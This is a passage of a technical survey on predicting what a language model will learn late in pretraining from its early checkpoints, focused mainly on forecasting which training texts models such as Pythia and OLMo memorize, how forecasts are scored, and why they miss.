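# Predicting what a language model will learn late in pretraining from its early checkpoints

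## What is being predicted, and how a forecast is scored

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers save copies of the network while they train it, and researchers have recently begun to study how well an early copy can be used to predict which training texts the finished model will recite, what it will be able to do, and how it will tend to behave. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) believed they were the first to forecast a fully trained model's behavior from its own partly trained versions.

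### How a training run works

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split a very large collection of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. The pretraining loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A network that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. After each batch of text, the training program changes the network's weights (its adjustable numbers, or parameters) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each update is called a step, and the learning rate sets how large the change is.

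A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at some training step. Developers keep checkpoints partly so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails.

The learning rate matters for forecasting because developers usually vary it during training. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained the larger of their two models, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. They raised the rate over the first 16.8 billion tokens, held it steady until 13.5 trillion, and then lowered it to a tenth of its peak by the end of the run. They switched to their best data when they began lowering the rate. Checkpoints from 13 trillion and 15 trillion tokens therefore differ in learning rate and data quality as well as in the amount of text seen. In *SwaFlow*, Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in a suite of experimental models by never lowering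 the rate, so the checkpoints differ only in the data seen.

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text. Post-training, which consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence. The model trains for a long stage on general text, then for a short "midtraining" stage on selected data, and then on long documents. After that, it is fine-tuned on example answers, trained on preferences between answers, and trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

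A common approximation gives the cost of pretraining:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derives the factor of six. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, takes about four. That paper leaves the vocabulary table's parameters out of N, but other researchers count them, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines the difference. Training a 12-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens takes roughly 2 × 10²² operations, and the 70-billion-parameter Apertus run took about 6 × 10²⁴, some 300 times as many. Within one run N stays fixed, so a checkpoint a tenth of the way through the tokens has used a tenth of the compute.

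Examining a checkpoint also takes compute. A forward pass takes about a third of the compute of a full update, so running the entire training set through seven checkpoints would take more compute than training the model did. In the memorization study, Biderman and colleagues avoided this by testing only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence.

### Where the checkpoints come from

Outsiders can do this research only because a few developers publish their checkpoints. The most widely used are those of Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 16 models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each with 154 checkpoints, and every size was trained on the same data in the same order. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens and each run about 300 billion. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) followed with two models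 of 6.7 billion parameters, publishing 360 checkpoints of Amber and 143 of CrystalCoder. *OLMo* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, released more than 500 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps, and Olmo 3 extends the practice to a 32-billion-parameter model. Apertus, from a group of Swiss universities, is the largest of these families. Its successor, described in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), also comes with checkpoints from each stage of post-training.

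How often a developer saves checkpoints matters as much as how many exist, because nobody can date when a model learns a skill more precisely than the gap between two checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) surveys checkpoint suites and shows that this gap varies widely. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Olmo 3's first stage has none between the start and step 1,000. SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens.

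These families are a minority. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited 41 model releases. Of these, 27 offered weights but little of the code and data behind them, and only two documented the compute of the final training run fully enough to meet the audit's criterion. *Crystal* (LLM360, 2024) argues that without open checkpoints, only those with the money to pretrain could study how training unfolds. The scarcity of open checkpoints also means that most published forecasts concern models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

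### Three targets

The narrowest target is whether the finished model memorizes a particular training text. A researcher prompts the model with the beginning of the text and counts the text as memorized if the model reproduces the continuation exactly. Anyone with the training data can check this yes-or-no outcome.

A test score measures an ability, such as answering science questions or doing arithmetic. A forecast can predict the final score or the emergence point, which is the loss or step at which performance first rises above chance or passes a fixed threshold.

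A disposition is a behavioral tendency, such as deceiving people or seeking power, that holds across situations. Dispositions are the hardest target to score. Researchers first have to agree on which behavior would count. A pretrained model also only continues text, whether the speaker is honest or lying, and the assistant whose behavior people care about does not exist until post-training.

### Four tasks that look alike

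A *within-run forecast* is a prediction about the end of a training run that uses only information from early in that run. In the memorization study, for example, researchers listed the sequences that checkpoints of a Pythia model could recite and compared each checkpoint's list with the finished model's.

A *prediction from smaller models* uses other training runs. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the prediction was made shortly after the run began, "without use of any partial results". The prediction was accurate, but it provides no evidence about what could have been predicted from GPT-4's own checkpoints.

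A *measurement of the current checkpoint* describes the model at that point in training and is not a forecast. Liu and colleagues ran all 360 Amber checkpoints through four standard tests. Scores on HellaSwag and ARC rose throughout, but scores on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, fell before rising. Someone extrapolating from the early MMLU scores would have forecast a decline.

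A *reconstruction* estimates a learning curve after the run is over. The literature usually calls this "predicting" the curve, which makes it easy to mistake for a forecast. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimated how accuracy on a task had developed without testing the model on that task along the way. They combined the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks that the model represented similarly internally. The estimates explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model. But the estimate for each step uses the other tasks' scores at that step, so a developer halfway through a run could not use the method to forecast the second half.

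### Scoring a forecast

For yes-or-no targets, the usual measures are precision, the share of predicted cases that turn out to be real, and recall, the share of real cases that were predicted. In Pythia's 12-billion-parameter run, the sequences the model recited about a sixth of the way through training predicted those the finished model would recite with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.50. Which measure matters more depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In their memorization study, Biderman and colleagues consider an engineer who wants to keep a model from reciting certain sensitive texts. A false alarm leads the engineer to discard a cheap, partly trained model, while a miss results in an expensive finished model that may leak the texts. They therefore prioritize recall and accept low precision.

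For a quantity such as loss or test accuracy, researchers report the extrapolation error, which is the gap between the predicted and actual values, often as a percentage of the actual value. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports relative errors of 0.05% and 3.6% for the test performance of two models, predicted from smaller runs with a twentieth of the compute. Relative error can make a poor forecast look accurate. For example, random guessing scores 25% on average on a four-option test. If the finished model scores 27%, a forecast of 25% has a relative error of only 7%, even though it predicts no improvement over guessing.

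Rank correlation measures whether a forecast puts things in the right order. With n items and no ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's predicted and actual rank. Perfect agreement gives 1, a reversed order −1, and an unrelated order about 0. Suppose a forecaster expects four skills to arrive in the order A, B, C, D and they arrive as B, A, C, D. Two items are off by one place each, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. Liu and colleagues found an average of 0.81 when they compared the acquisition order of skills across 45 pairs of models. The measure ignores timing: two runs can agree perfectly on order while one takes ten times as many tokens to get through it.

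These numbers are hard to interpret without the lead, which is how far ahead the forecast reaches. A forecast of the end of a 300-billion-token run from its checkpoint at 30 billion tokens has a lead of 90 percent of the run, or a factor of ten in compute. Calculating the lead requires knowing where the run will end. Apertus was planned for 9 trillion tokens but was trained on 15 trillion, so a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion was halfway through the planned run but less than a third of the way through the actual one.

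A forecast also needs a trivial baseline for comparison. In an invented example, a finished model will reproduce 100 of 1,000 training sequences. An early checkpoint already reproduces 60 of the 1,000, and the finished model will still reproduce 55 of those.

| Forecast | Sequences flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: most texts are never memorized, so flag none | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 90.0% |
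| Nothing will change: flag what the checkpoint recites now | 60 | 55 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 95.0% |
| Method A | 70 | 56 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 94.2% |
| Method B | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 96.0% |

Method A is right 94 percent of the time, which is worse than assuming no change. It finds one more real case than that baseline but raises nine more false alarms. Method B finds 25 more real cases and raises 15 more false alarms, which an engineer worried about leaks would accept. Its advantage hardly shows in the last column because the 900 sequences that never become memorized dominate that score. The Pythia memorization figures above belong in the second row because the "prediction" there is the checkpoint's current list.

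A trivial baseline is sometimes hard to beat. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) describes attempts to pick the most promising of many image-recognition networks partway through training. Among simple networks, selecting by current accuracy was enough to keep a nearly optimal one. In more mixed groups, current accuracy was misleading, and ranking by forecast final accuracy instead cut the average shortfall of the best network kept from 0.064 to 0.0017. Most of that gain came from using the learning curve alone, and adding statistics of the weights provided the rest.

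### Why developers want forecasts

The most obvious reason to forecast is to save money. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including about 47 days of pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. A developer who learns in the first week that a run will fail can stop it.

Developers can also change course during a run. The Apertus team tried a faster, lower-precision number format late in training, saw the loss jump after roughly 300 billion tokens, and went back to an earlier checkpoint. Forecasting the jump might have saved them those tokens. Changing the data late in a run can also work. Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7 and 21 percent of some Pythia runs with most pronouns switched to feminine forms, and bias on a targeted test fell. Such interventions complicate scoring. If a forecast prompts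 a developer to alter a run, researchers can't observe whether the predicted outcome would have occurred, so they need runs that nobody altered in response to a forecast.

The third use of a forecast is to give testers time to prepare for dangerous abilities. Post-training of the Olmo 3 model took about nine days. If testers discover a dangerous ability only when pretraining ends, they have little time to design tests for it before the assistant is ready.

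Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place these uses in a larger program. They object to the habit of repairing a model's faults after training without asking how the faults arose, and they propose three goals of increasing difficulty. The first is to predict a property of the model before the run finishes, ideally before it begins. The second is to intervene, which means recognizing during a run that it is heading toward a bad result and redirecting it. The third, still a long way off, is to design training by choosing the desired properties in advance and building a procedure that reliably produces them. Their example is an image generator that should draw women in each profession at the rate recorded in US labor statistics. Matching the training data to those rates does not achieve this, and neither does any other current training method.

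One view is that prediction is routine for pretraining loss and that recent work has extended it to some benchmarks, but that abilities in general, biases, robustness and safety-relevant behavior cannot yet be predicted. On this view, prediction alone is also not enough, because a fitted curve can be accurate without explaining anything.

A forecast used to decide whether to stop or continue a run does not need a theory behind it if it beats its baseline. Theory becomes valuable when a new run differs from those used to fit the curve, as a run at a new scale or on new data always will. Many practitioners would say that engineering is enough, since experiments, benchmarks and fixes after training have produced better systems year after year. Biderman and colleagues accept that success but call it fragile, because without a theory developers cannot anticipate failures, and what works at one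 scale is a limited guide to the next.

Two further objections concern priorities. Some researchers would have AI systems search for better training methods, whether or not humans understand the results. The position paper responds that this speeds up iteration on products whose failures nobody understands. Some safety researchers think harms from deployed models are too pressing to wait for theory. The paper disagrees with them only slightly, because it accepts short-term safeguards and proposes adding to them.

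The objection most relevant to forecasting is that neural networks are too complex, and their training too random, for any useful theory. Biderman and colleagues answer that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes, and that partial regularities such as the scaling of loss already constrain what to expect. Their answer shows that some properties are predictable, but not which ones. The same paper cites evidence that near an emergence point, random variation between runs can split models into groups that behave differently. When that happens, the best possible forecast is a probability, and we can't tell from a single finished run whether a forecast of 70 percent was good.

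## Predicting which training texts will be memorized

A single finished run can test millions of memorization forecasts, although it cannot show whether one 70 percent forecast was good. In a 2023 study, Biderman and colleagues asked whether a developer can tell, before paying for the whole run, if the finished model will reproduce a particular text. Earlier research had mostly measured how much models memorize on average, which is little help to a developer whose data contain one patient's medical record.

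### What counts as memorized

A string is *k-extractable* if it occurs in the training data and the model generates it when prompted with the k tokens that come before it. Suppose the training data contain the sentence "Their email address is me@alice.com". If a model continues the prompt "Their email address" with "is me@alice.com", the continuation is 3-extractable, counting each word as one token. Biderman and colleagues prompted the model with the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and compared the next 32 tokens it generated with the 32 that follow in the training data. The model always generated the most probable next token.

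The *memorization score* is the share of those tokens that the model gets right:

score = (number of positions where the generated token equals the true token) / 32

One of the study's examples uses ten tokens instead of 32. The prompt is "The patient name is", and the true continuation is "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States." The model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom." It gets the first name, the pronoun and the last word of the country wrong, so seven of the ten tokens match, including the full stop, and the score is 0.7. A text counts as memorized only if its score is exactly 1. Because the comparison goes position by position, one extra word near the start can make every later token a mismatch.

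This test can miss memorized texts. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), which also requires an exact match, reports that longer prompts draw out more training text, so a sequence that seems unmemorized in a 32-token check might still leak when a user supplies more context. The test can also count texts that the model never saw word for word, though this is a less serious fault for a developer worried about leaks. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 sequences that a checkpoint of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 could complete, deleted every verbatim copy from the training data and trained the model again. The new model could still complete a significant fraction of them. Many of the original sequences were software licenses and other boilerplate, which a model can piece together from similar documents.

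### Checking a run against its own checkpoints

Biderman and colleagues needed models with public training data, a known data order and many checkpoints. In early 2023, only Pythia met all three requirements. The training data differed slightly between models in the older GPT-Neo family, some BLOOM models had only three checkpoints from partway through training, and Cerebras-GPT had none. Because Pythia models of different sizes shared a data order, the researchers could also compare them text by text.

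They tested seven checkpoints, taken after 23, 44, 65, 85, 105, 126 and 146 million training sequences, the last being the finished model. Each checkpoint's forecast was the list of sequences it could recite.

The scoring covers only the first 23 million sequences because the earliest checkpoint had not been trained on the later ones and could not have memorized them. If the scoring had included later sequences, nearly every one that the finished model memorized would have counted as a miss. The results therefore describe about 16 percent of the training data, and the earliest checkpoint provides no forecast for the rest.

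These results are for the 12-billion-parameter model. The last column comes from a second version, which the same team trained on a copy of the data with duplicate documents removed.

| Sequences seen (millions) | Share of the run | Precision | Recall | Recall, deduplicated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 | 0.523 |
| 44 | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 | 0.595 |
| 65 | 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 | 0.658 |
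| 85 | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 | 0.724 |
| 105 | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 | 0.820 |
| 126 | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 | 0.920 |

If the model recites a sequence at an early checkpoint, that reliably predicts that it will recite the sequence at the end of training. It still recites more than nine in ten of the sequences that it recited at the 23 million checkpoint. *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering* (Leybzon and Kervadec), which tracked memorization through training, reports a consistent pattern. Models tend to keep the examples they memorize early, while they repeatedly forget and relearn many others.

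The main weakness of predictions from early checkpoints is low recall. The earliest checkpoint had already been trained on every sequence in the test, but it could reproduce only half of those that the finished model could. One plausible cause is that duplicates of the same texts appeared later in training. To identify nine in ten of the sequences that the finished model will reproduce, a developer has to wait until the run is 86 percent complete, when there is little compute left to save.

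Biderman and colleagues advise developers to put sensitive texts at the very beginning of the training data, because a checkpoint can only be tested on texts it has already been trained on. At the time, experiments on Pythia suggested that a text's position did not affect whether the model memorized it. Later work overturned that result, as Biderman and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 position paper. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) reports that memorization in Pythia depends on both the data order and the learning rate. Moving a text to the front therefore affects its memorization as well as making it testable early. This probably helps the developer, since models tend to recite texts more readily when they were trained on them recently, but a forecast for a text at the front does not apply to a copy near the end.

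### Comparing checkpoints with smaller models

A developer could instead train a smaller model on all of the data and see what it memorizes. This covers every text, wherever it falls in the training order. The next table shows how well the fully trained smaller Pythia models predict what the 12-billion-parameter model memorizes. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so each model's share of the compute equals its share of the parameters.

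| Smaller model | Approximate share of the 12B model's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 160M | 1.3% | 0.948 | 0.289 |
| 410M | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1.0B | 8% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| 1.4B | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 2.8B | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 6.9B | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |

The pattern is clearest for the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. The large model memorized almost everything that the smallest one did, but those sequences made up less than a fifth of all it memorized. Biderman and colleagues call the rest "emergent" or "semi-emergent" memorization, meaning that large models memorize texts that the behavior of small models gives no reason to expect.

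For the same compute, smaller models predict memorization slightly better than early checkpoints. The 1.4-billion-parameter model takes 12 percent of the full run's compute and has a recall of 0.554, while the large model's checkpoint at 16 percent has a recall of 0.500. At 58 percent of the compute, recall is 0.795 for a smaller model and 0.711 for a checkpoint. The comparison is rough because the checkpoint figures cover only the first 23 million sequences.

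It also treats the two kinds of compute as equal, which makes checkpoints look somewhat worse than they are. If the check finds no problem and the developer continues, the first 16 percent of the run was needed anyway, whereas training a 1.4-billion-parameter model only as a test adds 12 percent to the compute of the large run. But the developer can test the small model before the large run begins, and it may also be useful as a product.

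The study also compares models of every size, stopped at different points in training, as predictors of what the finished 12-billion-parameter model memorizes. In most research on scaling, quantities like these fall on a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. Here the curves bend, and the best predictor depends on the budget:

- Below about 1 percent of the full run's compute, a larger model trained briefly beats a smaller one trained for longer.
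- From about 1 percent, models that cost the same have about the same recall, whatever their size.
- From about 10 percent, the smallest model that can use up the budget is best.

Roughly a tenth of the full run's compute would be enough for a 6.9-billion-parameter model stopped at 23 million sequences, a 2.8-billion one stopped at 65 million, or a 1.4-billion one stopped at 126 million. Based on the study's finding, the 1.4-billion model is the best choice. The precision curves are even stranger, with the 12-billion-parameter model's own checkpoints far out of line with all the smaller models. Biderman and colleagues report these patterns without explaining them. For compute budgets above about 1 percent of the final run's, they recommend training the smallest model that can use the whole budget without training on more tokens than the final run will.

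### What a clean check is worth

A developer who abandons the 12-billion-parameter run because of a false alarm at 23 million sequences wastes 16 percent of the compute. A miss can waste all of it, even if nobody is harmed. The low recall therefore matters much more than the high precision.

How much reassurance does a clean result provide? Let p be the share of sensitive texts that the finished model will memorize, r the recall and q the precision. The checkpoint flags a share pr/q of all texts, and p(1 − r) are memorized later without having been flagged. The risk that remains for a text with a clean result is

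remaining risk = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr/q)

Suppose p is 1 percent, which is realistic for Pythia, since the finished 12-billion-parameter model memorized 1.62 percent of its sequences. Out of 10,000 sensitive texts, the model will memorize 100. The checkpoint at 23 million sequences flags 50 of these, along with a handful of false alarms. The other 50 are among the roughly 9,945 texts it does not flag, so the risk for a text that is not flagged falls from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent.

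Developers usually have more than one text to protect. If they have 100, and each is independent of the others, the chance that the finished model memorizes at least one is 63 percent before any check. If a check at 23 million sequences finds that none of the 100 has been memorized, the chance is still 40 percent. Waiting for the checkpoint at 126 million sequences would bring the risk for a single text below 0.1 percent, but by then 86 percent of the compute has been used.

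A flag is far more informative than the absence of one, because it raises the probability that a text will be memorized from 1 percent to roughly 90 percent. Early checkpoints are therefore useful for finding texts to remove, but they are a poor way to confirm that the rest are safe. These calculations also assume that sensitive texts follow the same pattern as the rest of the training data. The study measured precision and recall over all kinds of text, and the results may differ between a phone number that appears once and a license that appears thousands of times.

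### The correction

An earlier draft of the study reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Its table swapped precision and recall in every row, so the checkpoint at 23 million sequences appeared to have a recall of 0.918 and a precision of 0.500, the reverse of the correct values. Biderman and colleagues attribute the inflated recall to an error in their analysis code and thank three readers for spotting errors in their results.

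The swap reversed the practical message. A recall of 0.918 would mean that a text's risk of being memorized by the full model fell from 1 percent to about 0.08 percent if the checkpoint at 23 million sequences had not memorized it. That is one-sixth of the true figure. The draft therefore told analysts that they could rely on an early checkpoint to predict what the model would *not* memorize, and it presented checkpoints as the answer to the poor recall of small models. The corrected version says that checkpoints are "not a silver bullet" and that every predictor requiring much less compute than the full run has low recall.

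The draft's claim that intermediate checkpoints predict memorization better than smaller, fully trained models still circulates. Biderman and colleagues dropped it from the abstract they published in the conference proceedings, which instead offers recommendations for a given compute budget, but in June 2026 their summary on EleutherAI's own website still had the old abstract. Even the 2026 position paper, which shares a lead author with the study, repeats the claim in one passage. In another, it correctly says that the method was insufficient, and it lists the prediction of individual memorized sequences as an open problem. Readers who encounter the 2023 result second-hand should check which version is being cited.

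### What later studies have repeated

The corrected pattern holds in two checks within Pythia. In the deduplicated models, recall at each checkpoint is within about 0.02 of the original. Biderman and colleagues also repeated the comparison with smaller models using a stricter definition of memorization, which required twice as many matching tokens. Recall fell from 0.197 to 0.140 for the smallest model and from 0.795 to 0.775 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, so the ranking did not change. Both checks come from the original team and use the same collection of text, with or without its duplicates.

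The closest thing to an outside replication is Liu and colleagues' analysis of Amber, which applied the same 32-token test to 1,000 sequences from each of the model's 360 blocks of training data. Amber had memorized more than 1 percent of them, and the sequences memorized at different checkpoints correlated strongly. Each checkpoint had also memorized its most recent training data much better than older data. This confirms, on a different model and dataset, that memorization persists from one checkpoint to the next. But the analysis reports no precision or recall, so it cannot confirm that an early checkpoint identifies only half of the memorized sequences.

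Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, retested a sample of the Pythia sequences listed as memorized in 2023 and found that between 10 and 20 percent no longer passed the memorization test. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, and the researchers suspect that tiny numerical differences between their hardware and software and the original team's were the cause. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and one wrong token in 32 is enough to fail the test. Some of the apparent errors in any forecast of memorization may therefore come from the test itself.

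At an early checkpoint, a recitation test gives only a yes or no, whereas the loss on a text shows how close the model is to reciting it. By step 10,000, about 7 percent of the way through training, Pythia's one-billion-parameter model already ranked the right token first for more than 80 percent of the tokens in the sequences it would eventually memorize. Eichin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 128 sequences, half of which the finished model had memorized. Using only the loss at step 10,000, the classifier separated the memorized sequences from the rest with 84.4 percent accuracy. Adding measurements of how training updates affect each text raised this to 90.6 percent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the extra measurements raised accuracy more, from 77.3 to 88.3 percent.

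Those figures look much better than a recall of 50 percent, but half of the texts in the sample were positive cases. In the example with 10,000 sensitive texts, a classifier that was right 90.6 percent of the time on both kinds of text would catch 91 of the 100 that matter and wrongly flag about 930 others. Some developers would accept that, because they could delete all of the flagged texts. However, Eichin and colleagues describe the classifier as a proof of concept and say that computing their measurements for a whole training set is infeasible.

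How much a large model will memorize is easier to predict than which texts it will memorize. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* reports that models as small as 410 million parameters can be used to predict the overall course of memorization in Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model, meaning how strongly training data affect the model and how long the effect lasts. The 410-million-parameter model identifies only 40 percent of the individual sequences that the larger model memorizes.

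Memorization is also easier to predict in fine-tuning, the shorter training that developers apply to a finished base model. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned a model once, recorded which texts it memorized, and trained a classifier to recognize them from measurements on the base model alone. They then ranked a million new texts by predicted risk before fine-tuning on them. On general web text, the riskiest 1 percent contained between 92 and 99 percent of the sequences the models later memorized. On chatbot conversations, the riskiest 10 percent contained only about a third of them.

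Predicting memorization in fine-tuning differs from forecasting a pretraining run, because the base model has already done most of its learning. The classifier also needs the results of one completed training run. A fine-tuning run takes little compute, but a pretraining run of the same size as the target would take as much compute as the forecast is meant to save. Training the classifier on a small model's results and applying it to a large model would take less. Borkar and colleagues found that their classifiers did carry over between model sizes in fine-tuning.

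## Why memorization forecasts miss, and whether the text itself predicts better

The earliest Pythia checkpoint in the 2023 study had already trained on every text in the test, but it could reproduce only half of those that the finished model reproduced. The set of texts a model can reproduce changes after any checkpoint because the model forgets some texts, trains on more copies of others, and gets better at predicting whole classes of text.

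### How a text fades

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, followed individual documents through the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents for source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. The Allen Institute had already released a model from the same run without these insertions. The researchers measured the difference between the two models' losses on each inserted document, then subtracted the same difference for its partner.

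For documents new to the model, one exposure lowered the loss at the end of the run by an average of 0.022 per token. A 32-token continuation with that average reduction becomes about twice as probable, which is seldom enough to make a model generate it verbatim.

The effect was much larger at first. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the run's 23,852 updates had a loss 0.084 per token lower at the next checkpoint, but only 21 percent of that gain remained at the end. Across all insertion times, 68 percent of the peak gain remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39 percent after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19 percent after 12,000 to 16,000. These figures understate the forgetting because the first measurement came, on average, about 500 updates after the exposure.

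The set of texts a model can recite also changes during training. *The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting* (Leybzon, 2024) tested 1.2 million texts from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at 112 checkpoints. The model recited 44,559 of them at one checkpoint or another, but only 26,423 of those (59 percent) when training finished. It stopped reciting some texts and later recited them again, so a list made midway through training can miss a text that the model recited before and will recite again.

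The model reproduced only 1,127 texts at every checkpoint after the untrained one. The earliest of these checkpoints came less than 1 percent of the way through the run, when the model had probably trained on very little of the sample, so it may have pieced many of these texts together from common patterns. Leybzon noticed that many of the longest-lasting texts follow a template, especially those with contact details.

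Loss can rise even on text that was never in the training data. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five small models and tracked their predictions for a million tokens of unseen text. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and in similar ways across the five runs. To measure forgetting, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each token's loss and added up the rises in the curve. The models learned common tokens earlier and forgot them less, particularly in common phrases. A developer can therefore predict some forgetting from word statistics computed before training.

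*Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) reports that larger models memorize faster and forget less. Eichin and colleagues confirmed the slower forgetting in Pythia but not the faster memorization. The forgetting rates in the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 therefore probably overestimate how fast a leading commercial model forgets.

### Copies and near-copies

Repetition counteracts forgetting. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers up to 32 times, the effect was almost exactly proportional to the number of copies, rising from 0.023 per token for one copy to 0.726 for 32. By the same arithmetic as before, 32 copies make a 32-token continuation about ten billion times as probable.

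*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in ordinary left-to-right training, the extraction of repeated book excerpts grew with the logarithm of the number of repetitions and then leveled off. Models that also learned to fill gaps in the middle of a text memorized more slowly at first, but on short passages with high repetition they could overtake models trained only left to right. So a curve that predicts extraction from the number of repetitions under one training objective may not hold under another.

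A developer who has the whole dataset can count how many copies of a text remain in the training still to come, which can't be determined from a checkpoint. It is less clear how many of the missed forecasts for Pythia those later copies explain. Removing duplicate documents barely raised the earliest checkpoint's recall, which suggests that later copies explain few of the misses. But the deduplicated dataset was smaller, so training on it took about one and a half passes, and many texts still appeared twice.

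Training on related texts can also bring a model closer to reciting a text, even if it doesn't train on that text again. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the loss on held-out scientific papers fell by 0.042 per token, apparently because the model had trained on other papers. That is more than the 0.023 reduction from training on a particular paper once.

### How the view on data order changed

In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues expected models to memorize more of the data that came late in training. They compared the spacing of memorized sequences in the training order with a Poisson process, in which events occur at random at a constant rate. The fit was extremely good, so they concluded that order had little effect on memorization.

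*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* overturned this result by measuring something different. For texts that the model trained on at step g, it estimates how much that training still helps at a later checkpoint c:

effect = (Y_c − Y_{g−1}) for the trained texts − (Y_c − Y_{g−1}) for held-out texts

Y is the average log-probability that the model gives to a text, and Y_{g−1} is its value just before the model trained on the texts. Suppose Y has since risen by 5 for those texts and by 3 for texts the model never trained on. The model's general improvement accounts for 3 of the 5, and memorization accounts for the other 2.

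The researchers applied this method to about 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out ones from the deduplicated Pythia runs. The immediate effect was strongest early in training and followed the learning rate. But by the end of the first pass through the data, many batches no longer had a measurable effect, and the last batches had the largest.

They suspect that the Pythia team found no effect because of its metric and statistics. Banaei and colleagues show how an order effect can go undetected. In their run, documents inserted after update 20,000 had a peak effect of only 0.022 per token, but 82 percent of it survived. Documents inserted before update 4,000 had a peak effect of 0.084, of which 21 percent survived. In both cases, the remaining effect was about 0.018. The learning rate was falling to zero throughout, so the late documents had a small initial effect and there was little time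 for it to fade. Anyone who examined only the finished model would conclude that nothing had been forgotten. Under a different learning-rate schedule, the smaller peak and higher retention would not cancel out.

Repetition may also have helped hide the effect in Pythia. Most of the texts that Pythia memorized appear many times in its training data, so the position of any one copy matters little.

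A 2026 study by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which Biderman and colleagues cite in their position paper, also supports the original expectation. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* found the same pattern in a larger model, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Texts introduced during the cooldown, the final phase of training, when the learning rate falls, were much easier to extract than earlier texts, even though the model had trained on the newer texts fewer times.

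That study also found that merging several finished models by averaging their weights, as developers sometimes do, can increase recitation. The merged OLMo 2 models often recited more than any of the models that went into them, although their loss suggested less overfitting. No forecast from a single run can catch this increase. Even after Banaei and colleagues put their model through OLMo 2's full post-training recipe, 89 percent of the average effect remained.

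How readily a model absorbs text may also change during training. Biderman and colleagues cite Duan and colleagues (2024) as finding that models absorb text most readily 10 to 20 percent of the way through. They suggest that a model earlier in training has spare capacity but has not learned enough about language to store text word for word. The evidence for this peak is thin. Duan and colleagues studied membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data, and their tests on Pythia barely outperformed guessing. The position paper also cites them for the claim that later checkpoints memorize more readily, which is hard to reconcile with an early peak.

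### What this means for placing sensitive texts early

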